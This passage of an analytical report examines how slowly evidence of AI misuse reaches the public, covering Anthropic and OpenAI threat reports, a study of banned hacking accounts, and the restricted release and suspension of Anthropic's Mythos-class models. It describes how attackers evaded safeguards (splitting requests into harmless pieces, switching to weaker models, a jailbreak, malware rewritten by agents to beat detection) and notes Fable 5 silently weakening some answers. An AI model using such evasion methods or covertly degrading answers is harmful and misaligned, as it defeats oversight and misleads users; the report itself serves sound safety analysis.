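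The conclusion is less secure for hacking. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had found no new tactics and no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. Anthropic had already stopped the espionage campaign but had not yet made it public. The two companies' findings are consistent, since OpenAI was describing its own models and Anthropic also found no fundamentally new attack techniques. But the spies had built their workflow around an AI model, Claude, and the attackers OpenAI described had not. Anyone who took OpenAI's conclusion as a description of AI hacking in general would have been wrong, and could not have learned of the campaign from a public report until November.

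OpenAI's later reports do not show whether the October 2025 finding about hacking still holds for GPT-5.4 or any later flagship model. The February 2026 report has no case study on hacking, and the disclosures from June to October 2026 in the table are about influence operations and scams.

### Attackers who use several companies' models

OpenAI sees only part of many operations because the attackers also use other companies' models. In October 2025 it reported that this was becoming more common. Chinese-speaking hackers had used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and improve malware, and had asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether they did so. Its February 2026 report described a user, probably Russian, who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and also asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini.

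ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Takaichi is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked on that request, but not that they prevented the harm. The campaign apparently went ahead anyway. The user's reports described operators running DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, on their own computers for such campaigns, though OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in this one.

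Attackers' use of several models also makes a new release harder to judge. An attacker may use one model for code, another for images and a third for translation, and can replace any of them when a better one comes out. OpenAI could have complete records of how someone used ChatGPT and still underestimate the operation if a competitor's new model had made another part of it much easier.

Published findings can help companies combine their evidence. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. The following year Anthropic exposed an operation that turned out to involve the same actor, and OpenAI said Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" had allowed it to make the connection. Private leads also help, as when Meta's tip started the investigation of the user who wrote about African politics.

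Companies can share evidence of misuse only if at least one of them can see it. The Chinese models in the Takaichi case are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without sending requests to the developer. The developer cannot monitor those copies or ban their users. Evidence of how an operation used such copies may come only from victims, a seized computer or, as in this case, an operator who describes the work to ChatGPT.

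## Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude

Anthropic published its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, on September 10, 2026, ten months after its account of the espionage campaign. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Between the two reports, Anthropic released six flagship models, from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1.

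The report has 36 case studies in six areas: ten on surveillance, nine on influence operations, six on conventional weapons, five on hacking, five on biological research and one on fraud. It also covers a seventh area, illicit distillation, by seven Chinese AI labs. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does this covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

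Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report. It did not say how much misuse it had found in total, as Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The number of cases in each area is therefore weak evidence of how common that kind of misuse is. Martin also reported that security experts had largely applauded the report. Unlike the November report, the September report included indicators of compromise.

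According to Anthropic, the attackers used its small, mid-sized and large models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, except in one distillation case. That case is probably the one involving Zhipu, a Chinese lab that tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up after running into its safeguards. Anthropic gave the exact model version in only two of the 36 case studies, both about biology, so outsiders usually cannot tell which version was misused, as with OpenAI's reports.

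### Four cases by date and model

The table shows how long the public waited for four of the cases. Anthropic did not date every stage, so the starting points differ.

| Case | Model | Starting point | Time to publication | New flagships in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Not named | Microsoft first sees the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, early May 2026 | About 4 months | 3 |
| Drone software team | Not named | Work begins, mid-May 2026 | About 4 months | 3 |
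| Influenza researcher | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic discovers the activity, May 2026 | 102 to 132 days | 2 or 3 |
| Virus grant application | Opus 5 | Release of Opus 5, summer 2026 | Less than 2 months | 1 |

Anthropic calls the espionage group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. When a security product recognized the group's malware, AI agents changed the malware until the product no longer recognized it. Doing this by hand used to slow hackers down.

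Anthropic did not say when this activity began or when it responded, but other companies had seen parts of the operation. Microsoft (2026) had been watching the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi networks since early May and published its findings on July 31, 41 days before Anthropic's report. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers*, AI-assisted operations went back to February. The AI used then may have been another company's, but if it was Claude, the public learned of it about seven months later, after Anthropic had released at least four more flagship models.

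ReversingLabs, a security company, says it identified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report, so defenders could have known about some of the group's attacks without it. The report added information about Claude's part in the attacks, which matters most to people judging the safety of AI models. The report's indicators of compromise may not stay useful for long, because a group that automatically rebuilds its malware can abandon a version soon after defenders learn to recognize it.

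The drone case has a clearer starting date of mid-May 2026, when a small team, probably of Russian freelancers, began using Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team meant the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. It tested some of the software on real hardware. The team claimed funding from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and did not consider the team a state entity.

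Opus 4.7 was the flagship when the team's weapons work began. Opus 4.8 came out about two weeks later, and Fable 5 twelve days after that. Anthropic stopped the team by the end of August, so the work lasted at most three and a half months. The team had created its nine accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Extra checks on new accounts would probably have missed the team, since its accounts were months old when the weapons work began.

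In May 2026 Anthropic also discovered that a researcher outside the United States had spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on avian influenza. The experiments could have produced a virus with greater pandemic potential, although the same research could help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain early. The researcher used Sonnet 4 and switched to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4. Anthropic's biology classifiers block such work on its stronger models, and the company concluded that the classifiers had pushed the researcher toward its weakest ones. It did not say whether the researcher had tried a stronger model first.

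Anthropic found this activity about a year after Sonnet 4's release, and the public learned of it 476 days after release, when there were already three newer Sonnet models. Slow detection accounts for little of this very long lag, because the researcher was using an old model. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help, which is little evidence of how much a newer model could have contributed. But the case shows that deprecating a weakly protected model may not end the misuse if another such model is available.

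Evidence of misuse can arrive quickly. Anthropic found and published one case within two months of releasing Opus 5. A reseller had given more than a dozen customers covert access to Claude and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it within days. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory.

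The reseller's account was suspicious regardless of what its customers wrote. Someone had created it with a random email address shortly before use, and its operators logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Investigators also did not have to wait for a victim to come forward or an experiment to take place.

The evidence that arrived quickly is also fairly weak. The application concerned weakening a virus, Claude's classifiers did not block it, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. The application is good evidence of what Opus 5 could and would draft within weeks of its release, but it does not show that anyone used the result dangerously.

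Some of the other evidence was much older. A French advertising agency had run about 70 fake news sites that used Claude to write and rewrite political stories. Anthropic linked the sites to each other partly through nearly identical articles they published within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, 364 days before the report came out. All six flagships mentioned above came out between those dates.

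### How the 2025 espionage method spread

In the 2025 espionage campaign, software directed many copies of Claude. Anthropic predicted that this method would spread, and in September 2026 it wrote that the method had "now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated".

One of these attackers, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, targeted European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in spring 2026, around half a year after the espionage report. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work in one large theft. Another criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates, used teams of agents to search for unknown flaws in security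 products.

Some of these attackers wrote their own software, and others downloaded public tools that automate much of the same work. Splitting a large job among several agents is also common in ordinary programming, so several groups could easily have had the same idea. The spread of the method is therefore not evidence that they copied the Chinese spies or learned it from Anthropic's report.

The report's cases support the conclusion that one person can now run a campaign that would recently have needed a team. CyberScoop went further, summarizing the report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. That seems somewhat too strong. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of what a typical criminal can do with Claude. People also still picked the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data, and no attack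 depended on an entirely new technique.

The spread may also let attackers misuse a new model sooner. An attacker who already has software like that used in the 2025 campaign, or can download it, may only need to connect it to the new model. Even an ambitious attack could then start within days of a release, which would give the developer more time to detect and investigate it before the next model is released.

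### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show whether misuse is becoming more serious overall. A larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), comes closer to showing this. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify their activity, so it omits some that Anthropic banned that year.

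The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog, which gave 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. They didn't multiply these scores because someone who built working malware but had no known victim would then get a zero, and they wanted such cases to count.

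The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 67% of them developed malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. In the second half of the year, more users were working inside networks they had already entered, and fewer wanted help with phishing. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, so the rise in risk did not come simply from users trying more techniques.

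The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to its software, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack without instructions. A safeguard that flags users for an unusually wide range of hacking requests could therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

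Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, since a company that improves at finding serious attackers will ban more of them even if their number stays the same. The study also seems to treat each account as a separate attacker. Some attackers have many accounts (one operator in the September report rotated through 29), so a few active groups could shift the percentages. Anthropic designed the risk score itself, so outsiders would need the underlying records to check the ratings of individual accounts.

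The study also spans several generations of Claude without separating them. The newest model at the start was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 before the period ended. Riskier use in the second half could be due to these stronger models, better software around them, or changes in which accounts Anthropic found. Comparing the scores of accounts that used different models in the same month would help. If the scores were similar, the new models would be a less likely cause of the rise.

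Anthropic published the study on June 3, 2026, at least 64 days after the last ban it covers. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out between the end of the study period and publication, and Fable 5 came out six days after publication. Customers deciding in June whether to trust Fable 5 had a detailed account of how people misused Claude, but it didn't cover any of the three newest flagship models.

### Why there was almost no reported misuse of the newest models

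A lack of reported misuse is reassuring only if Anthropic would probably have found any misuse that occurred. For the Mythos models, the lack of reports mainly reflects restricted access, since Anthropic offered them only to selected organizations. At least one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Fable 5 is more informative because the public could use it. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for both. It hardly appears in the September report, and the possible reasons have very different implications for its safety.

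#### A short time on the market

Fable 5 was available for only about 64 of the 274 days from December 2025 through August 2026, because of the interruption in June. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, the day after that period ended.

As a rough estimate, suppose the 36 case studies outside distillation were spread evenly over the period, and Fable 5 would have accounted for a tenth of the cases that occurred while it was available. We would then expect about 0.8 Fable 5 cases (36 × 64/274 × 0.1). If cases occur independently, there is a 43% chance of seeing none. If misuse also takes a month to find, the expected number falls to about 0.4 and the chance of seeing none rises to 64%.

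The result depends heavily on how popular Fable 5 would have been with attackers. If its share were 30% instead of 10%, and detection were immediate, we would expect 2.5 cases, with only an 8% chance of seeing none. These numbers are only illustrative, because Anthropic chose case studies that were interesting rather than picking them at random. But they show that Fable 5 could have gone unmentioned even if its safeguards had been no better than those of older models.

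Opus 5 is some counterevidence, because Anthropic found a case of misuse even though the model had been available for less than eight weeks by the end of August. But one case could easily be luck, and Opus 5 may have had more users.

#### Fewer users

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* refers to a relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5. Its price may be one reason. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

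Many attackers have little reason to pay for the strongest model. In the report's one fraud case, Claude posed as thousands of different people on a network of dating apps and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. A cheaper model can write flirtatious messages well enough for this purpose. Price matters less to hackers who run their attacks on stolen API keys, as several groups in the report did, because the key's owner pays.

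#### Stronger safeguards

Zhipu gave up on Fable when the safeguards made its results worse, which is the clearest example of those safeguards working. In biology, the influenza case suggests that classifiers on stronger models had already deterred at least one user before Fable 5 came out.

These safeguards are much less likely to explain why Fable 5 is missing from cases of other kinds of misuse. According to Forrester, the filters that can send a question from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They are not aimed at political propaganda, profiles of dissidents or romance scams. Influence operations, surveillance and fraud make up 20 of the 36 case studies, and Fable 5 appears in none of those 20. Some of the surveillance cases also involved malware, which the filters might have caught, but for most of the 20, Fable 5's short time on the market, high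 price or small number of users is a better explanation.

If someone asks Fable 5 for help with an attack and the filters have Opus 4.8 answer instead, Anthropic could record the case under either model, and it did not say which. Some attempts to misuse Fable 5 could therefore appear in the report as misuse of Opus.

#### Attackers moving to weaker models

After giving up on Fable, Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another US company. Anthropic wrote that they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. By June, Anthropic had released two newer Opus models but still sold Opus 4.6.

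Similarly, when Claude refused a request on a platform serving biologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the people involved showed or stated why they moved. It also makes the lack of misuse on Fable 5 less reassuring, since some of the misuse continued elsewhere. But moving to a weaker model can make an attacker less capable. Anthropic estimated that the influenza researcher got substantially less help from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 than a more capable model would have given.

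Labs that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning had another reason to avoid Fable 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, says that some newer defenses against distillation applied only to Fable 5 as of mid-July. But Anthropic called those defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

#### Limits of detection

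In one respect, Anthropic should find misuse of Fable 5 more easily than misuse of older models. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester. Some customers use other Claude models under agreements that prevent Anthropic from keeping any record of their conversations. The biologists' platform used a service with this kind of agreement to hide what its customers were asking.

But records help only if someone recognizes the misuse in them. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, who then had more success by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Hackers with stolen API keys appear in Anthropic's records as the legitimate customers who own the keys.

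People who can get around Fable 5's safeguards may also be unusually good at avoiding detection. If so, Anthropic would miss the cases that matter most. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but there might not be any even if it did.

A short time on the market and few users probably explain most of the gap in influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Safeguards and a move to weaker models probably explain more of the gap in hacking and biology, though the evidence comes from a handful of cases. The September report doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards will hold up against a year of determined attempts.

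### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Rates would be more useful than a list of cases. Anthropic could publish how many misuse cases it found per million sessions during, for example, each model's first 60 days of availability. If the rate were far lower for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, neither a short time on the market nor a small number of users could explain the difference.

Records of blocked attempts would help show whether safeguards were responsible. If many people tried to misuse Fable 5 and almost all failed, its safeguards deserve much of the credit, but if hardly anyone tried, Anthropic would have learned little about how strong they are. Anthropic has at least some of these records, since its investigation of the biologists' platform began with a request that a classifier had blocked.

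Investigators could see how often attackers switch models by listing the models that each known attacker tried, in order. A switch from Fable 5 to an older model soon after several refusals would suggest that the safeguards caused it. An attacker who never tried Fable 5 may have been satisfied with a cheaper model. The drone team may still have been working when Fable 5 returned in July, so its history would be worth checking. Some attackers leave for another company's model, so developers would have to compare records to track them.

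None of these figures would reveal misuse that Anthropic failed to notice. Anthropic could estimate how much it misses by having trusted testers imitate attackers on Fable 5 and on older models, without telling the investigators, and counting how many testers the investigators catch. It could also search a sample of traffic systematically instead of waiting for an alert. It has done this in biology, where it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search of Fable 5's traffic would be stronger evidence than the lack of a case study.

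Later reports may provide some of the answer. If Anthropic reports misuse of Fable 5 that began in July or August 2026, slow detection will have been part of the explanation. This requires companies to keep publishing such cases. According to Martin, David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned after the September report that companies will stop publishing them unless someone rewards or requires it.

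## Mythos Preview and Fable 5: restricting a model before misuse is seen

In the cases described so far, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to people who had already misused a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model because of what it could do in tests, before anyone outside the company could misuse it. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public with new filters, but withdrew it after three days because of a US government order.

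### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote code to exploit many. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

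Anyone with access to the model could have looked for similar flaws and exploited them before the software's makers fixed them. Anthropic therefore offered the model, through Project Glasswing, to 11 large companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own code.

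Anthropic's rules probably did not require it to restrict the model. Its compliance framework has two tiers of hacking risk, and the higher tier is for models that can run whole operations on their own using new methods of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places even the slightly stronger Mythos 5 in the lower tier. The company restricted the model based on its judgment of the test results.

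It also planned to develop new safeguards and try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. That was probably Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organizations would join. It also said that no developer Anthropic knew of, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as strong enough for general release. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic product manager said the company had become more confident in its guardrails. This explains the decision to release the model, but not why Anthropic's public assessment changed so much in a week.

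### How Fable 5 reached the public

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on June 9, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. The two are the same model, but Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the filters on hacking, and everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. The API blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason. Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

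The hacking filter works in two stages. A small detector checks the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, whose output helps determine whether they are blocked. The second stage can be slower and more careful because it handles only a small part of the traffic. The closer check helps with the problem described earlier, that most requests a single classifier flags may be harmless.

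Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers had generated. It could therefore build them before anyone had misused Fable 5, but real attackers may try attacks that the testers did not.

Fable 5's safeguards did well in early tests. ExploitBench is a set of tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, though nobody was trying to evade them. In a separate program, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, and found none. UK AISI made some progress toward one in a brief test.

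Anthropic said it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker before any large-scale use. The safeguards therefore depended partly on Anthropic's ability to detect attacks after release.

### How keeping records for 30 days helps investigators

Anthropic began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and all the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies this rule on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it. It can keep records longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it.

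These records are most useful against attackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces. If a classifier flags someone's request on the 20th day of an operation, investigators can review the previous 19 days of records to see what the person was building. They can also estimate when the misuse began, a date that was missing or vague in several of the earlier cases. When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, investigators can search recent traffic for anyone else who used it. Engineers can also use the records to find harmless requests that a classifier blocked by mistake.

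Keeping records for 30 days is enough for some investigations. Anthropic finished investigating the 2025 espionage campaign less than 30 days after the first confirmed attack, so records from the start would still have existed. The Russian drone team worked for up to three and a half months. If Anthropic had noticed it only at the end, more than two months of ordinary records could have been gone.

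Many businesses objected to the rule. In August, The Stack reported that Anthropic was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would leave the data on their own infrastructure, where Anthropic's automated tools would monitor it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* seems to overstate the change that followed in September by calling it a reversal, because Anthropic's release notes still list the 30-day requirement for both models and allow exceptions by express authorization. For customers with an exception, automated tools may still catch misuse, but Anthropic's investigators may have no earlier conversations to read unless the customer kept them.

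### The suspension of June 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US government bars all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdraws both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

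The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The reasons for concern are still fairly clear. Nine weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had considered such abilities too dangerous for general release. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using them, and researchers had found a gap within days.

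Anthropic replied the same day that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supported this with tests showing that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the code that exploited one of them.

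Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic set its filters. It made them block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic called this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It judged that every jailbreak reported by June 30 had stayed within the margin or gone only slightly beyond it. But to an outsider, a jailbreak that reaches only the margin can look like a failure of the whole system.

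If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit attackers, who could have done the same things with Opus 4.8. But the tests cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so they do not show whether a similar technique could have unlocked more. The potential harm was also larger than with earlier models. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 without safeguards completed 78% of the measured steps toward a working attack, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8.

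Anthropic also argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent such jailbreaks. This is a good argument against withdrawing a model over every jailbreak, but it would be much weaker if a jailbreak unlocked abilities that no other public model had.

Neither side pointed to an attacker who had used the jailbreak. The dispute was about how to interpret a test, and three days of public use could not have settled it. Anthropic's September report described almost no misuse of Fable 5, but even that report came too early to be strong evidence.

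### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

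Anthropic built it in at most 18 days. A researcher who reports a jailbreak can usually give engineers a working example they can use immediately. In a misuse case, investigators often have to reconstruct the method from the attacker's records first.

Anthropic also set up a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks, and began forming a team to watch for reports around the clock. It started drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. If weaker models really can do the same things, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure.

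The change most relevant to the evidence lag was Anthropic's promise to notify the government of misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity to the government, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic's own version is somewhat narrower. The company promised to notify officials of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" and to give them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It promised to act quickly but set no deadline.

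If Anthropic keeps this promise, the government will learn of misuse sooner than the public. In the espionage case, Anthropic contacted the authorities about seven weeks before publishing its report, so the promise partly formalizes what the company already did. Other developers and outside researchers won't learn any sooner unless the government shares the information.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

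On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI sent it the names of potential customers and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

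CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview.

OpenAI went along with the request because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a process that companies could use repeatedly.

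Officials described the government's role inconsistently. After reports that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official cited a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing and makes government testing voluntary. About a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

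Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also objected that the government had published no criteria and offered no way to appeal. A developer deciding when to release its next model therefore could not know what test result would satisfy the government, or how long the restriction would last.

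### How much time restricted access buys

Restricted access gives defenders a head start. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, and attackers can no longer use the ones they fix, whichever model the attackers have. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part. Some of the flaws were probably still unfixed when Fable 5 came out.

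The head start also depends on competitors. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI reported 24 days later that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One benchmark doesn't show that the models are equal, and OpenAI released its model with safeguards. Still, if Anthropic had restricted its own models for a year, public access to such abilities would have been delayed by much less than a year.

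### Why a vetted group reveals little about attackers

A short preview ends before most misuse investigations would be finished. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Anthropic may have needed as many as 24 days to detect and investigate the espionage campaign, and it handled that case quickly.

The preview group is also too small to be likely to include an attacker. Suppose that one user in 100,000 tries to use a new model for a serious attack. Among 100 million users, that would be 1,000 people. If 20 preview companies each give the model to 500 employees, the chance that even one of those 10,000 users is an attacker is about 10%, and vetting should lower it further.

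Seeing no attackers in the preview would therefore be very weak evidence that there would be few after a wider release. Even if the 10,000 users were a random sample of the public, finding no misuse among them would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million users would include about 30,000 attackers.

A preview can answer other questions well. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would let legitimate users finish normal work, and 20 cooperative companies can report that within days. Glasswing partners could show what experts can do with Mythos 5. But because they used it without the hacking filters, their work revealed little about how well those filters would protect Fable 5.

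Anthropic's plan to try its safeguards on an Opus model first could supply some of the missing evidence. Anyone can attack the filters on a public model, and a successful attack does less harm if the model is weaker. Opus 4.7 had been out for 54 days when Anthropic released Fable 5. That was long enough to find some quick attempts, but perhaps not slow or well-hidden ones. The evidence would also not cover attackers who had no interest in Opus 4.7 but would try hard to misuse a stronger model.

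### The cost to legitimate users

Restrictions affect far more honest users than attackers. If Fable 5's filters are triggered in 4% of sessions, most of the affected users are probably doing ordinary work. Biologists and chemists were affected more than others because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A biologist could get little benefit from Fable 5 in their own field without joining a small program for vetted researchers.

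Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when they asked for help with building advanced AI models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. After strong criticism from developers, Anthropic changed this within two days so that users would know when it happened. The article still described it as reasonable to offer a full version to a few organizations and a limited one to the public while security teams prepared. In April, the programmer Simon Willison had similarly called the extra time that Mythos Preview's restricted release gave trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

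The trade-off is harder on defenders outside the trusted group. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the most advanced security tools, and Glasswing had room for about 200. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may need help as much as a large bank, but is less likely to get access. In October Anthropic expanded a separate program in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access that block less of their work.

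## Anthropic's Risk Reports: reassessment every three to six months

Rolling reassessment means repeating the risk assessment of released models on a schedule or when new evidence arrives. It lets a developer account for misuse it could not have known about before release. Anthropic reassesses its models in its Risk Reports, which cover catastrophic risk across all of them and are separate from the system cards it publishes with each release. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second on August 14. In the second, it corrected a rating from the first after discovering that some of its biological safeguards had been off for eleven months.

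### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The first version required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the extra days had let its teams improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

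Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought these gaps probably hid little, and it did not attribute them to the deadline. But the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

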